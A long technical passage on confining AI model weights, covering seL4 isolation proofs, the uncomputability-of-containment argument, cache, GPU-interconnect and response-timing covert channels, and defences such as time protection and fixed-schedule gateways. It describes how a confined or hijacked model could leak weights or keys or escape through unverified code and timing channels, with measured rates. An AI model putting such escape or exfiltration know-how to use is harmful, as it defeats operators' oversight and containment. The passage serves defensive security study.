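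Proving nonleakage directly about seL4's C code would have taken decades of labour. By 2009, a team had already spent about 25 person-years proving functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Murray and colleagues could therefore prove nonleakage for the specification and carry the result over to the code. They estimate that this cut the effort to about a tenth. They first had to remove from the specification any open choices that a program could observe. The code had sometimes settled such choices by looking at internal data, and each of these cases was a possible storage channel.

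The effort took about 51 person-months over 21 months. About 23 of these went on removing open choices from the specification, 26 on the information-flow proof itself and 2 on a new scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next. The proof is 27,756 lines long, about three for every line of C, and is written in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs.

seL4 needed the new scheduler because, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, the group's account of the project, the original one leaked information through its decisions. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, describe how this can happen. A scheduler might decide whether to run Low's program by checking whether High's is ready, and Low could then detect what High was doing. Older definitions of noninterference could not express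 this leak. They took it as given which party performs each action, whereas a kernel has to look up who is running. The replacement scheduler gives each partition a fixed share of time in a fixed order.

### A channel that the proof exposed

The best example of what the method can find is a storage channel in how seL4 deletes objects. The kernel deletes an object, such as a mailbox for messages, when somebody deletes the last capability that refers to it. If two partitions each hold a capability to the same mailbox and one deletes its own, what the kernel does next depends on whether the other still has a copy. The existence of the capability is therefore a storage channel, because one partition's behaviour affects what the kernel does for the other. Murray and colleagues report that nobody on the project had explicitly considered this channel, including people who had worked on seL4 for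 years, but that it became apparent early in the proof.

The team closed the deletion channel without changing the kernel. When the first program sets up the machine, it puts an extra copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a container that no partition can open. Because nobody can delete these copies, no partition ever deletes the last copy of a shared capability, and deletion has the same result regardless of what other partitions hold. The team then had to prove that this precaution was sufficient. The drawback is that links between partitions are permanent, because destroying a link would send a signal in both directions.

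The proof exposed another channel through interrupts, the signals devices send to make the processor respond to them. seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. The fix was to turn off every interrupt except the timer's and have programs check their devices at intervals. The only changes to the C code were the new scheduler and one minor edit to make verification easier. The rest of the security came from rules for setting up the machine.

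This partly answers Lampson's worry about listing channels. The people doing the proof did not need to think of the deletion channel in advance, because a step of the proof could not be completed until they dealt with it. But a proof can only expose channels included in its description of the machine.

### Comparing the assumptions with an AI server

Published security proofs have often failed in practice. Murray and colleagues write that a proof can fail because its reasoning is invalid, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the property does not mean what people thought it did. A small, well-tested part of Isabelle checks every step of the seL4 proof, so invalid reasoning is very unlikely. The assumptions are a much greater concern for a server that runs a large model on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that models need.

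| Assumption in the proof | Why it matters | A server full of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware matches the proof's model of it | Data left in a part the model omits could pass between partitions | Each accelerator has its own memory, internal software and scheduler, none of them in the model |
| One processor | Partitions take turns and never run at the same moment | Many processor cores and several accelerators all run at once |
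| No direct memory access by devices | A device could read or overwrite memory without asking the kernel | Accelerators and network cards normally move their data this way |
| Only the timer interrupt is on | The kernel does not isolate other interrupts | Drivers commonly use interrupts, though some can check their devices at intervals |
| Links between partitions are fixed | Removing a link sends a signal | Workable for a server with one job, awkward if jobs come and go |
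| Timing is outside the proof | Programs can signal through delays | Programs share caches, memory and connections, all of which affect speed |

An operator could accept fixed links and the interrupt rule, which mainly require discipline. Direct memory access is a much bigger obstacle. It lets a device read and write main memory without the processor's involvement, and an accelerator would be very slow without it. The obvious remedy is an IOMMU, a unit in modern machines that restricts which memory each device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of seL4 accounts for it.

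The hardware assumption is the broadest. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. If the kernel never read these registers and didn't clear them between turns, one partition could leave data there for the next. The proof might still hold, because its model would not include the registers. An accelerator holds tens of gigabytes of data in places that seL4's model does not include. When that data is the weights, activity on the accelerator matters more than activity in the kernel's own memory.

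The seL4 confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant channel. The Trustworthy Systems group writes of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers only the channels in the model, which include all storage channels inside the kernel but exclude timing channels.

### The state of the proofs in 2026

The proofs now cover more processors than they did in 2013. In the second half of 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced that Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which most phones and some servers use. The versions for 32-bit Arm and for RISC-V, an open processor design, already had one. For 64-bit x86 processors, which many AI servers use, the seL4 Foundation lists only a proof of functional correctness, which shows that the kernel follows its specification but not that it keeps partitions'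 data secret from one another.

Each new hardware feature requires more proof work. A talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) explains that the Arm proof had to cover virtual processors, which seL4's security proofs had not included before. An accelerator is far more complicated, and its maker may not publish a full description of it. The seL4 Foundation's current summary, *seL4 Proofs*, still lists ordinary multicore seL4 as unverified, though a 2024 roadmap from the Foundation includes a verified multicore version among its plans. The summary adds that confidentiality holds between the partitions of the fixed timetable, not between any two programs on the same machine.

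The original proof assumed that the compiler translates C into machine code correctly. That assumption has weakened since 2013, because some configurations now have a further proof that the machine code behaves as the C code does.

The record so far is good evidence for the method within its limits. The seL4 Foundation reports that testing and use since 2009 have revealed no functional-correctness defects in the verified code. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, including the code that starts the machine and the code that depends on assumptions about the hardware. Version 17.0.0, released in 2026, concentrated on these areas, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. A confined model trying to escape an seL4 machine would probably have a better chance of finding a flaw there than in the verified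 code.

An operator could still use seL4 to run a small gateway between the inference server and the internet, in the position of Rushby's encryption controller. Trustworthy Systems has worked with Australia's defence science agency on a related device, a display that lets one person work safely with networks of different secrecy levels. A gateway needs few programs and no accelerators, so it comes much closer to meeting the proof's assumptions. Its network cards would still have to work without direct memory access, or the operator would have to trust hardware that the proof does not cover.

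### The claim that containment is uncomputable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues mathematically that no algorithm could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than the best human minds. This seems to make attempts at confinement futile. The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

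The argument derives a contradiction from the assumption that a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), exists. This checker always finishes, and it returns "true" exactly when running the program R on the input D would harm humans. For any program T and input I, one can build a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T stops, carries out an instruction that harms humans. T does nothing to the outside world while it runs, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T halts on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

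The proof is correct. It is a case of Rice's theorem from 1953, by which no algorithm can decide a nontrivial question about the behaviour of every program. Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input. They define a machine as "containable" if a control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise.

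*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. People have proved a particular operating system correct even though no procedure can judge every program, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

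That last suggestion is less practical now, because agents routinely write and run code, and a model that could not do so would be much less useful. Knowing that a model is one particular program also does not help much if the program consists of trillions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

A better reply is that confinement restricts what a program can reach, whatever the program does, so it doesn't depend on predicting the model. The seL4 proof covers every possible program in a partition, including those for which nobody could decide whether they halt. If HaltHarm runs in a partition with no link to the outside and T halts, the program reaches its harmful instruction, but the instruction affects nothing beyond the partition. If T runs forever, the outside is also unaffected, so the operator doesn't need to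 know whether T halts. Alfonseca and colleagues regard formal verification as useless here because it works only for restricted classes of programs, but in this arrangement only the kernel has to be simple enough to verify.

Their own proof relies on isolation of this kind. It works only if T is harmless while it runs, which they justify by saying that a Turing machine, the idealised computer used in the theory, is isolated from the external world. They also require the checker to simulate the dangerous program "in an isolated situation".

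The theorem rules out a perfect gatekeeper that blocks every harmful action and no harmless one. A cautious gatekeeper can block everything without predicting anything, but it fails the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues because it also blocks harmless actions. They would answer that total isolation means giving up the machine's benefits, a drawback they discuss. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it differs from the claim in their title.

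The difficulty returns when answers have to leave the partition. Inspecting an answer's text cannot settle, for every possible receiver, whether it carries part of the weights, because any string can stand for any data under a code that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that approximate checks may help as long as people accept some errors, and a content filter on answers would be one such check. An upload limit avoids this problem because the bits leaving a machine can be counted without knowing what they mean.

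## Timing channels in shared processors and accelerators

The proof for seL4 does not cover timing channels. Two programs on a verified kernel can affect each other's speed because they share a processor, even if they have separate memory and no permission to communicate.

The best-known cause of timing channels is the cache, a small memory that holds copies of recently used data and can be read much faster than main memory. A cache is too small to hold every program's data, so each program that runs displaces some of what the previous one left there. When the previous program resumes, some of its reads are slow, and which ones depends on what the other program did. A program that knows a secret can therefore use the cache as a covert channel by varying how much of the cache it fills. A program can also reveal a secret unintentionally through its ordinary work, which security researchers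 call a side channel.

Processors hold other traces of recent activity. Branch predictors record which paths a program took at earlier branches, so the processor can start early on the instructions likely to come next. The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent translations between the addresses programs use and locations in physical memory. Prefetchers track patterns in a program's memory reads to fetch data in advance. Manufacturers leave this state out of a processor's official description so they can redesign it freely.

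To leak weights through a cache, an attacker would need a program that can read them, such as a hijacked inference server, and a second program on the same machine with a less restricted connection to the outside. This covert channel matters only once the operator has restricted the server's ordinary outputs. Side channels can matter sooner, because an agent running code beside a program that handles encryption keys may be able to infer the keys without controlling that program.

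### How time protection works

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) proposes that operating systems should control programs' effects on one another's timing as strictly as they control access to memory. The design groups programs into security domains. When domains share hardware that holds state, the operating system must either split it between them or reset it to a fixed condition before the next domain uses it.

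The kernel splits the large caches, which several cores (the parts of a processor that execute programs) may share. It hands out memory in pages, typically of 4 KB, and a page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold its data. Pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour". If no two domains have pages of the same colour, they can't displace each other's data from the cache. A cache of size S has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size and w is the number of slots that could hold any given piece of data. A 1 MB cache with w = 16 and 4 KB pages has 16 colours.

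Colouring does not work for the caches, predictors and TLB inside each core, because they are too small to divide and most use addresses that the kernel does not control. The kernel therefore resets them whenever the core switches domains. Resetting works only if domains take turns on the core. Hyperthreading lets some cores run two programs at once, so the operator must turn it off or give both hardware threads to the same domain.

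Resetting a cache creates another channel. The processor must first save any changed data to main memory, so the reset takes longer if the last program changed a lot, and the next program can measure the delay. The kernel therefore pads each switch between programs to a fixed length, long enough for the slowest possible reset. On an Arm processor, the length of the switch leaked about 1.4 bits each time without padding and no detectable information with padding.

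The kernel also leaves traces in the cache. When Ge and colleagues coloured the programs' memory but let two domains share a kernel, the domains could still communicate at 395 bits per second through the traces left by their kernel requests. Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel reduced the leak from 0.79 bits per attempt to 0.0006. The design also blocks each domain's device interrupts while another domain is running, because a domain could otherwise send a signal by choosing when to interrupt the other.

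### Leakage before and after

In these tests, one program sent random values and another timed its own work. Ge and colleagues then calculated how much the timings revealed about each value, in millibits (thousandths of a bit). Random noise makes even a closed channel appear to leak slightly. To allow for this, they shuffled the timings, which destroyed any real connection to the values, and repeated the calculation 100 times. They counted a result as a leak only if it exceeded the threshold they got from the shuffled data.

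| Hidden state | Processor | Unprotected (millibits) | Time protection (millibits) | Noise threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cache in the core | x86 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TLB | x86 | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Second-level cache | x86 | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Data cache in the core | Arm | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Second-level cache | Arm | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The second-level cache on the x86 processor still leaked 50.5 millibits per attempt. Ge and colleagues attributed this to the prefetcher, because turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above the threshold of 4.1. At 500 attempts per second, the rate in their kernel test, the original leak would come to about 25 bits per second. Copying 1 TB at that rate would take about 10,000 years, but copying a 256-bit key would take only about ten seconds.

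None of the figures is an upper limit on capacity. The unprotected rates come from simple encodings, and the researchers note that better ones could send more. The protected results are consistent with a closed channel, but Ge and colleagues note that sampled data "can never prove that a leak does not exist". A real leak of several bits per second could go undetected below a threshold of 39.7 millibits.

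The design also stopped a side channel. On an unprotected machine, an attacking program on one core could follow the cache activity of the encryption program GnuPG on another core closely enough to reveal GnuPG's secret key. With colouring, the attacking program could no longer detect that activity.

Time protection added little overhead in these tests. Switching between domains on the x86 processor took about 30 microseconds, compared with less than 1 microsecond without protection and 271 microseconds when every cache was emptied. With switches every 10 milliseconds and a hostile program on the same core, standard benchmark programs ran between 5.5 percent slower and 5.8 percent faster than without protection. Some ran faster because protection stopped the hostile program from displacing their cached data.

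### A reset instruction in the processor

The x86 processor had no instruction for resetting just the caches inside a core, so Ge and colleagues had the kernel fill those caches with other data to displace their contents. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) instead added a reset instruction, fence.t, to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor, and tested it with an experimental version of seL4.

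Without protection, the core's data cache leaked 1,629 millibits per attempt, enough to send a 256-bit key in under a third of a second. Filling the cache from software reduced the leak only to 1,165 millibits, because the processor chose pseudorandomly which data to displace, so the kernel could not guarantee displacing all of it.

An early version of fence.t cleared the main caches and predictors but left a leak of 10.7 millibits, above the threshold of 1.6. Part of that leak came from small components such as the circuit that chose which cache entry to replace. A second version cleared those as well, but a leak sometimes reappeared, reaching 248 millibits in one measurement. The reset signal had reached different components at slightly different moments, so a component still holding old data could affect one that was already clear.

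The final version clears everything in the core by default, except what a program needs to continue, such as its register values. This removes the weak point of Lampson's scheme, which required designers to list every component that might leak. The data cache result fell to 21.9 millibits, below its threshold of 27.8. In ten tests covering five kinds of hidden state and two cache designs, only one result exceeded its threshold, at 13.5 against 13.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

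Padding was essential. Without it, the reset instruction increased the leak through switching time from 1.3 bits to 7.3, close to the test's maximum of 8. With padding, the leak was 1.4 millibits, below the threshold. At 1 GHz and 1,000 switches per second, the whole mechanism would use 0.3 percent of processor time with a cache that saves changes immediately and 2.1 percent with one that saves them later. It increased the processor's area by 0.13 percent.

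### How far the proofs have got

The older seL4 proof could not simply be extended to hidden state such as caches. If one domain had permission to send information to another, the property it proved let the receiver learn anything the sender could observe. Once the model includes caches, that permission covers their contents, so the property would allow a timing leak wherever it allowed a message. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition.

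Their definition compares two states of the machine, s and t, from the viewpoint of an observing domain u. If s and t agree on the schedule, on everything u can already see, and on whatever the running domain may deliberately send to u, then the resulting states must still look the same to u after the next step it can observe. What the running domain may send never includes hidden state or the clock, but u can see both when it runs. If a secret has changed the cache or delayed the switch, the resulting states will look different to u and the proof will fail.

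Sison and colleagues proved this property in about 7,900 lines of Isabelle for a general model of an operating system. The model assumes that the hardware can reset its hidden state, that the kernel has divided the caches correctly, and that the longest time each operation can take is known. The model is therefore a template for verifying a real kernel.

In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues began applying the template to seL4. Because compilers and processors can change the order in which the kernel reads and writes memory, they tracked only the set of addresses that the kernel might touch while it serves a domain. If every address in the set belongs to that domain, the order does not matter, and the proof can cover every possible order.

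Buckley and colleagues showed that no secret reaches hidden state that another domain can see if seL4 keeps to the permitted addresses, satisfies a strengthened version of its old confidentiality property and switches domains correctly. They had not yet proved that the real kernel meets these conditions. Measurements on the RISC-V processor agreed with the theory. Separate kernel copies reduced one leak from 9.6 millibits to 0.1, the noise threshold. These findings apply to a single core without hyperthreading.

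The full proof was still unfinished in September 2026, when Sison reported on its progress at the seL4 Summit (*Where are we with Time Protection?*, 2026). The team had dropped its first method of tracking addresses, which recorded each address as the kernel used it. Under that method, even reading memory changed the recorded state, but many of seL4's existing proofs assumed that reading changes nothing. The record changed in more than 125 places. After the team had repaired some of the breakages, more than 685 remained in the proofs about the abstract specification alone, and the lower levels would have added more.

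The new approach fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel's references to objects never point outside it. According to the seL4 Summit's programme, this removed the main cause of the breakages. The steps stood as follows:

| Step | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Define time protection and prove it for a general model | Done in 2023 |
| Prove it for seL4's abstract specification | In progress; the proof about object references is the missing part |
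| Carry the result down to the C code | Begun |
| Build communication between protected domains | In progress |
| Verify that communication | Still to come |

For the C code, the team is building on *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025), which demonstrates the method on a small part of the kernel and argues that it will scale to the rest. According to the project's web page, Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, work stopped when an Australian grant ran out and restarted after a German agency announced new funding in January 2025. PlanV, a company in Munich, is to verify the hardware design of fence.t, on which the kernel proof depends.

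Even a finished proof would not cover most servers. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, July 2026) explains that the x86 and Arm processors Sison's group evaluated could not reset many parts of their hidden state or, in some cases, switch those parts off. A kernel cannot make up for this. The group now works on Cheshire, a RISC-V platform that has fence.t and a large cache that the kernel can divide into partitions of any size and clear one partition at a time.

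### Sending data one way

The proofs under way concern domains that never communicate, but an inference server has to receive prompts. An operator might put the network software in one domain and the weights in another, and want data to flow only inward on the link that carries prompts. Shared memory would make this link fast. But when the domain holding the weights reads a prompt, it changes what is in the cache, and the network domain can detect the change by timing its own access to the same memory. The link would therefore carry information both ways, even if only the network domain can write to it.

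*A Usable System Model for Time Protection* (Sethu, 2025) tested ways to prevent this on seL4. Copying the data between separate areas of memory during the switch removed the channel, and Sison puts the overhead at roughly 19 to 34 percent per page. The kernel has to allow for the slowest possible copy every time.

Setting aside one cache colour for the shared memory would avoid the copy, but it wastes space on a processor with only 16 colours, and the kernel still has to reset that part of the cache at each switch. Sethu's hardware could not reset that part separately, so software loaded known data into it instead. This still leaked once the shared area exceeded a certain size, again because the processor replaced cached data pseudorandomly. Buckley and colleagues had already concluded that no series of ordinary reads and writes could reliably put a cache into a known state unless the manufacturer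 disclosed the cache's replacement policy. The team is now using Cheshire's divisible cache and adding padding to its reset.

### Shared links and GPUs

Cores, memory and accelerators exchange data over interconnects, which have limited bandwidth. If one program sends a lot of data over a link, another program's data has to wait, and the delay can carry a signal. Time protection does little to prevent this because a link, unlike a cache, holds no state that the kernel could erase afterwards, and colouring does not help because all the traffic uses the same wires. Closing the channel would require giving each domain either fixed time slots, which stay empty when the domain has nothing to send, or an exactly enforced share of the bandwidth. Intel processors can limit each core's memory bandwidth, but Ge and colleagues judged this feature too approximate to stop a covert channel. Their design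 avoids the problem by letting only one domain run at a time, across all cores.

Letting only one domain run at a time would waste capacity on an AI server, where several graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common accelerators, work at once. NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over a fast interconnect called NVLink. *NVBleed* (2025) measured covert channels through NVLink on an NVIDIA DGX-1 server and on machines rented from Google Cloud, with the sending and receiving programs inside the same virtual machine (a simulated computer that a cloud company rents out). One channel used delays from competing traffic and reached 1.88 kilobits per second on Google Cloud. Another read counters that record activity on the links, which makes it closer to a storage channel.

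At 1.88 kilobits per second, leaking 1 TB of weights would take about 135 years, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about a seventh of a second. This is the best rate measured for one design, so an operator cannot treat it as an upper limit.

An operator could remove the counter channel by denying programs access to the counters. The channel created by competing traffic is harder to remove, because fixed time slots would slow down a model spread over several GPUs, which have to exchange data for every token. The practical option is to give a whole group of linked GPUs to one domain.

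The time-protection proofs do not extend to accelerators. Applying the same method to a GPU would require its maker to provide a way to reset all its hidden state and a reliable upper limit on how long the reset takes. It would also require preventing interference on the links.

### One tenant per machine

Cloud companies make money by letting customers share hardware, and Ge and colleagues assumed they would not give each customer a separate processor. The developer of a valuable model has more reason to pay for one. If a machine runs only the inference server, no other customer's program can measure the timing of its caches or links.

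This removes the receiver but leaves the channel open. Monitoring software, network drivers and tools that run the model's code may share the machine with the weights, and any of them could become a new receiver if an attacker or the model took it over. In the *NVBleed* tests, both programs belonged to the same tenant, so a rule against sharing with other customers would not have separated them. The operator would also have to move the monitoring software, drivers and tools to other machines, especially any program with freer network access than the server has. The seL4 gateway described earlier would be safer on its own small computer than in a partition beside the weights.

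A closed channel stays closed no matter what software somebody installs later, but a dedicated machine is safe only as long as its list of programs is correct. Dedicating the machine is still the better choice for now, because it works on existing x86 servers and GPUs. However, it doesn't stop customers from timing the answers they receive over the network.

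## Timing that outsiders can observe

A customer can learn something from when an answer arrives as well as from its contents. A hijacked inference server could signal a 1 by answering at once and a 0 by waiting. The answer's words would be unchanged, so recomputing it would not reveal the signal. The model itself has less control over timing. It cannot control when each token is sent, but it can delay the end of an answer by making the answer longer.

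If the sender can hide data in the answers, their timing adds almost no capacity, because an ordinary network packet holds up to about 12,000 bits. Timing matters once the operator checks or limits what the answers contain.

### Why a buffer leaves the channel open

An obvious remedy is a buffer between the server and the network that delays packets irregularly, so their departure times no longer match the times the server chose. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated how much information still gets through. In their model, a queue handles one packet at a time, and each takes a random amount of time. The sender chooses when packets enter the queue, and the receiver sees only when they leave.

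Suppose the handling times are exponential, which means that a packet is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has already taken. If the queue can handle μ packets per second on average and the sender sends λ per second, the capacity is

C(λ) = λ ln(μ/λ) nats per second.

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Sending more packets gives the sender more gaps in which to encode a message, but it also makes the queue longer, which blurs the gaps. As *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* explains, the best compromise is λ = μ/e, where e is about 2.718. The capacity is then

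C = μ/e nats per second, or about 0.53μ bits per second.

A buffer that handles 100 packets per second therefore leaves a timing channel of about 53 bits per second.

Exponentially distributed delays are best for the defender because they give the timing channel the lowest capacity for a given average handling time, as Anantharam and Verdú proved. A constant delay is much worse because a receiver with a perfect clock can subtract it from every departure time and recover the sender's timing exactly.

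Longer random delays slow the leak but do not stop it. In *Robust decoding for timing channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú considered a queue that adds time to each packet to jam the signal. By their formula, if the average handling time rises from 10 to 100 milliseconds, the sender can still leak about 5.3 bits per second. This increase cuts the leak to a tenth, but it also cuts the queue's capacity for legitimate packets to a tenth.

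The sender might also benefit from seeing when packets leave the queue. Anantharam and Verdú showed that this does not raise the capacity if the delays are exponential. Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, found a condition under which it raises the capacity for other kinds of delay, so an operator cannot assume in general that letting the sender see departure times is harmless.

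An upload limit that counts only the contents of packets also misses any information carried by their timing. In a shorter paper with the same title, Anantharam and Verdú (1994) considered a buffer that releases single bits at an average rate of μ per second. It can carry more than μ bits of information per second because the gaps between the bits are informative too. With exponential delays, the excess is about 6 percent. With packets of thousands of bits, it is a negligible share of the total.

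### Releasing answers at fixed times

To close the timing channel, the operator has to make packet release times independent of the computation. A gateway can send one packet of a standard size at fixed intervals, using filler when it has no real data. The gateway must be outside the inference server's control, since a hijacked server could ignore the schedule.

Fletcher, Ren and colleagues, in *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, measure the bits a schedule can leak as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different timing patterns an observer could see. If a program can either act or wait at each of T steps, there are 2<sup>T</sup> patterns, so it can leak T bits. A fixed schedule has only one pattern and leaks log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

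Fletcher and colleagues applied this to a secure processor, which has to hide a customer's data from the machine's owner. The owner can watch when the processor uses its memory. An earlier design, Ascend, used memory at strictly regular intervals. A program that needed data early had to wait for the next interval, and if it needed nothing, the processor made a dummy request. They found that this added more than 50 percent overhead in performance or power.

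Filler is less useful for protecting weights than for protecting privacy. An eavesdropper can't tell encrypted filler from real data, but a customer who decrypts the stream can see which ticks carried only filler and read a message from the pattern. If the customer may be the intended recipient of the weights, the gateway has to hold the whole answer and deliver it at a fixed time after the prompt. Users would no longer see answers appear word by word, and an answer that took three seconds to compute might arrive after a minute. An answer that misses the deadline still leaks information, but the gateway can limit the timing leak to one bit per prompt by replacing the late answer with a standard error message.

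*Mirage* (2026) shows how much delay even a narrower defence can require. Inference servers reuse computations from earlier prompts, so a prompt that begins like an earlier one gets a faster answer, and an attacker can use this to find out what other customers have asked. *Mirage* slows the fast answers down. Delaying only the first token is unsafe, because the server goes on generating while that token waits. Matching the average slow answer is not enough either, so *Mirage* pads to the 97th percentile, because methods that added less delay left differences that an attacker could exploit. To avoid slowing ordinary users, it delays only traffic that looks like probing. That is reasonable against a curious customer, but a hijacked server could signal to a customer who behaves normally.

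### Limiting how often the schedule changes

Since a fixed schedule has such high overhead, Fletcher and colleagues also tried one that could change occasionally. They divided a program's running time into 16 periods and let the processor choose one of four memory access rates for each. That allows 4<sup>16</sup> timing patterns, so the leak is at most 16 × log₂ 4 = 32 bits, even if a malicious program influences every choice. The changing schedule lowered the overhead, relative to no timing protection, to 20 percent in performance and 12 percent in power. The program's finishing time can leak up to another 62 bits, because they allowed for programs of up to 2<sup>62</sup> processor cycles, about 150 years.

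These limits apply to one run, and Fletcher and colleagues warn that N runs can leak N times as much. For an inference server, every prompt is a new run. At 32 bits per prompt, leaking 1 TB would take 250 billion prompts, while leaking a 256-bit key would take only eight.

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a more general method that works with any source of outputs. A "mitigator" between the source and the outside world predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them only at the predicted times. While the predictions hold, an observer sees a fixed schedule and learns nothing from the timing. If an output is not ready in time, the observer notices the gap, and the mitigator adopts a slower schedule.

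In a simple version, the interval between outputs starts at one unit of time and doubles after every miss. By the time N misses have happened, at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>N−1</sup> = 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 units have passed. A system that runs for T units can therefore have at most log₂(T + 1) misses. The times of the misses determine everything the observer sees, and each has at most T + 1 possible values, if one counts "never". The total leak is then at most

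L(T) = [log₂(T + 1)]² bits.

With a unit of one millisecond, this comes to about 1,200 bits in a year. A plain buffer that handles 1,000 packets per second could leak about 17 billion bits through timing in the same period.

This method adds delay. After 20 misses, the interval is more than 17 minutes, so a source that is often late would almost stop the service. Askarov and colleagues describe a class of mitigators that can meet any chosen limit on the leak, but a stricter limit makes the system slower.

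The operator also has to keep the same schedule running from one conversation to the next. If every conversation started a fresh schedule, a one-minute conversation could leak up to about 250 bits. A service with a billion such conversations a day could leak 1 TB in about a month, if the recipient could observe them all.

### How much leakage evaluators tolerated

Few operators would accept these delays to remove a very slow channel, so evaluators of secure computers had to decide how slow a channel had to be to be acceptable. The US Department of Defense published its criteria in 1985 in a document known as the Orange Book. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, calls a channel's bandwidth "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second. The department chose that threshold because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak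 data that fast.

Under the guideline, channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings because many slow channels were built deeply into a system's design and were expensive to remove. The guideline also recommended that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

These limits are strict for weights if they apply to the whole service rather than to each server separately. At 100 bits per second, a 1 TB file would take about 2,500 years to leak. The same limits offer almost no protection for a 256-bit key, which would leak in under three seconds at 100 bits per second and in 43 minutes at the auditing threshold.

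Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that the fault lies in using capacity alone. Capacity describes the rate a channel can sustain over a very long time, which is the right measure for a long file but can be badly misleading for a short message. The two researchers, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, gave the example of a channel that sends its first bit in 1 tick of a clock, its second in 2 ticks, its third in 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is

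lim n/(2<sup>n</sup> − 1) = 0 as n grows.

The channel has zero capacity, yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. In another of their examples, a channel that also has zero capacity sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

Similarly, the doubling mitigator's long-run leakage rate falls towards zero, which closes the channel to a file of several terabytes. But its limit on total leakage reaches 256 bits after about 66 seconds, and from then on the formula no longer rules out the loss of a key. To protect a secret that short, the operator needs to limit the total number of bits leaked as well as the long-run rate.

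Moskowitz and Kang proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. The operator specifies a tolerable leak by the length of the message, the time it takes and how accurately it arrives. Even an inaccurate copy of a key can be enough for a thief, because someone missing 20 of the 256 bits has only about a million possibilities to try. An operator would therefore have to keep the total leak far below the length of the key. Changing the key regularly helps only if nobody has already copied the weights encrypted with the old one.

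Fletcher and colleagues keep the key that encrypts data leaving their processor where the confined program cannot read it. This is safer because the program can influence the timing of memory requests but cannot use that timing to reveal a key it does not know. An operator cannot hide the weights from the inference server in the same way, because the server has to compute with them.

Moskowitz and Kang also doubted that designers could eliminate covert channels from practical systems, partly because reliable systems need acknowledgements. If a public network sends prompts to a secret system, it needs confirmation that they arrived, and the secret system can send a signal by varying when it confirms. They proposed a "pump", a buffer that stores each message and confirms it itself, after a random delay based on the recent average of the secret system's response times. They called the pump "quasi-secure".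 It makes even a short covert message slow to send, and it reduces performance only slightly if the two sides work at about the same speed.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Language models already leak information through timing and packet size without anyone trying to send it. Most services stream their answers, sending each token, or a few at a time, as soon as the model generates them. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but adds only a constant amount to its length. Someone on the network path, such as an internet provider, can therefore see the size and timing of each piece.

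In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this was enough to reveal a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to recognise the target topic from the encrypted traffic. They then tested the classifiers on wordings not used in training.

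The score summarises how many target conversations a classifier finds and how few false alarms it raises. A perfect classifier would score 100 percent, and guessing would score about 50. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. Classifiers usually scored higher using size than using timing. For Mistral's large model, they scored 100 percent using size alone and at most 64 percent using timing alone. For GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's servers, the scores were much closer, at 91 percent for size and 85 percent for timing.

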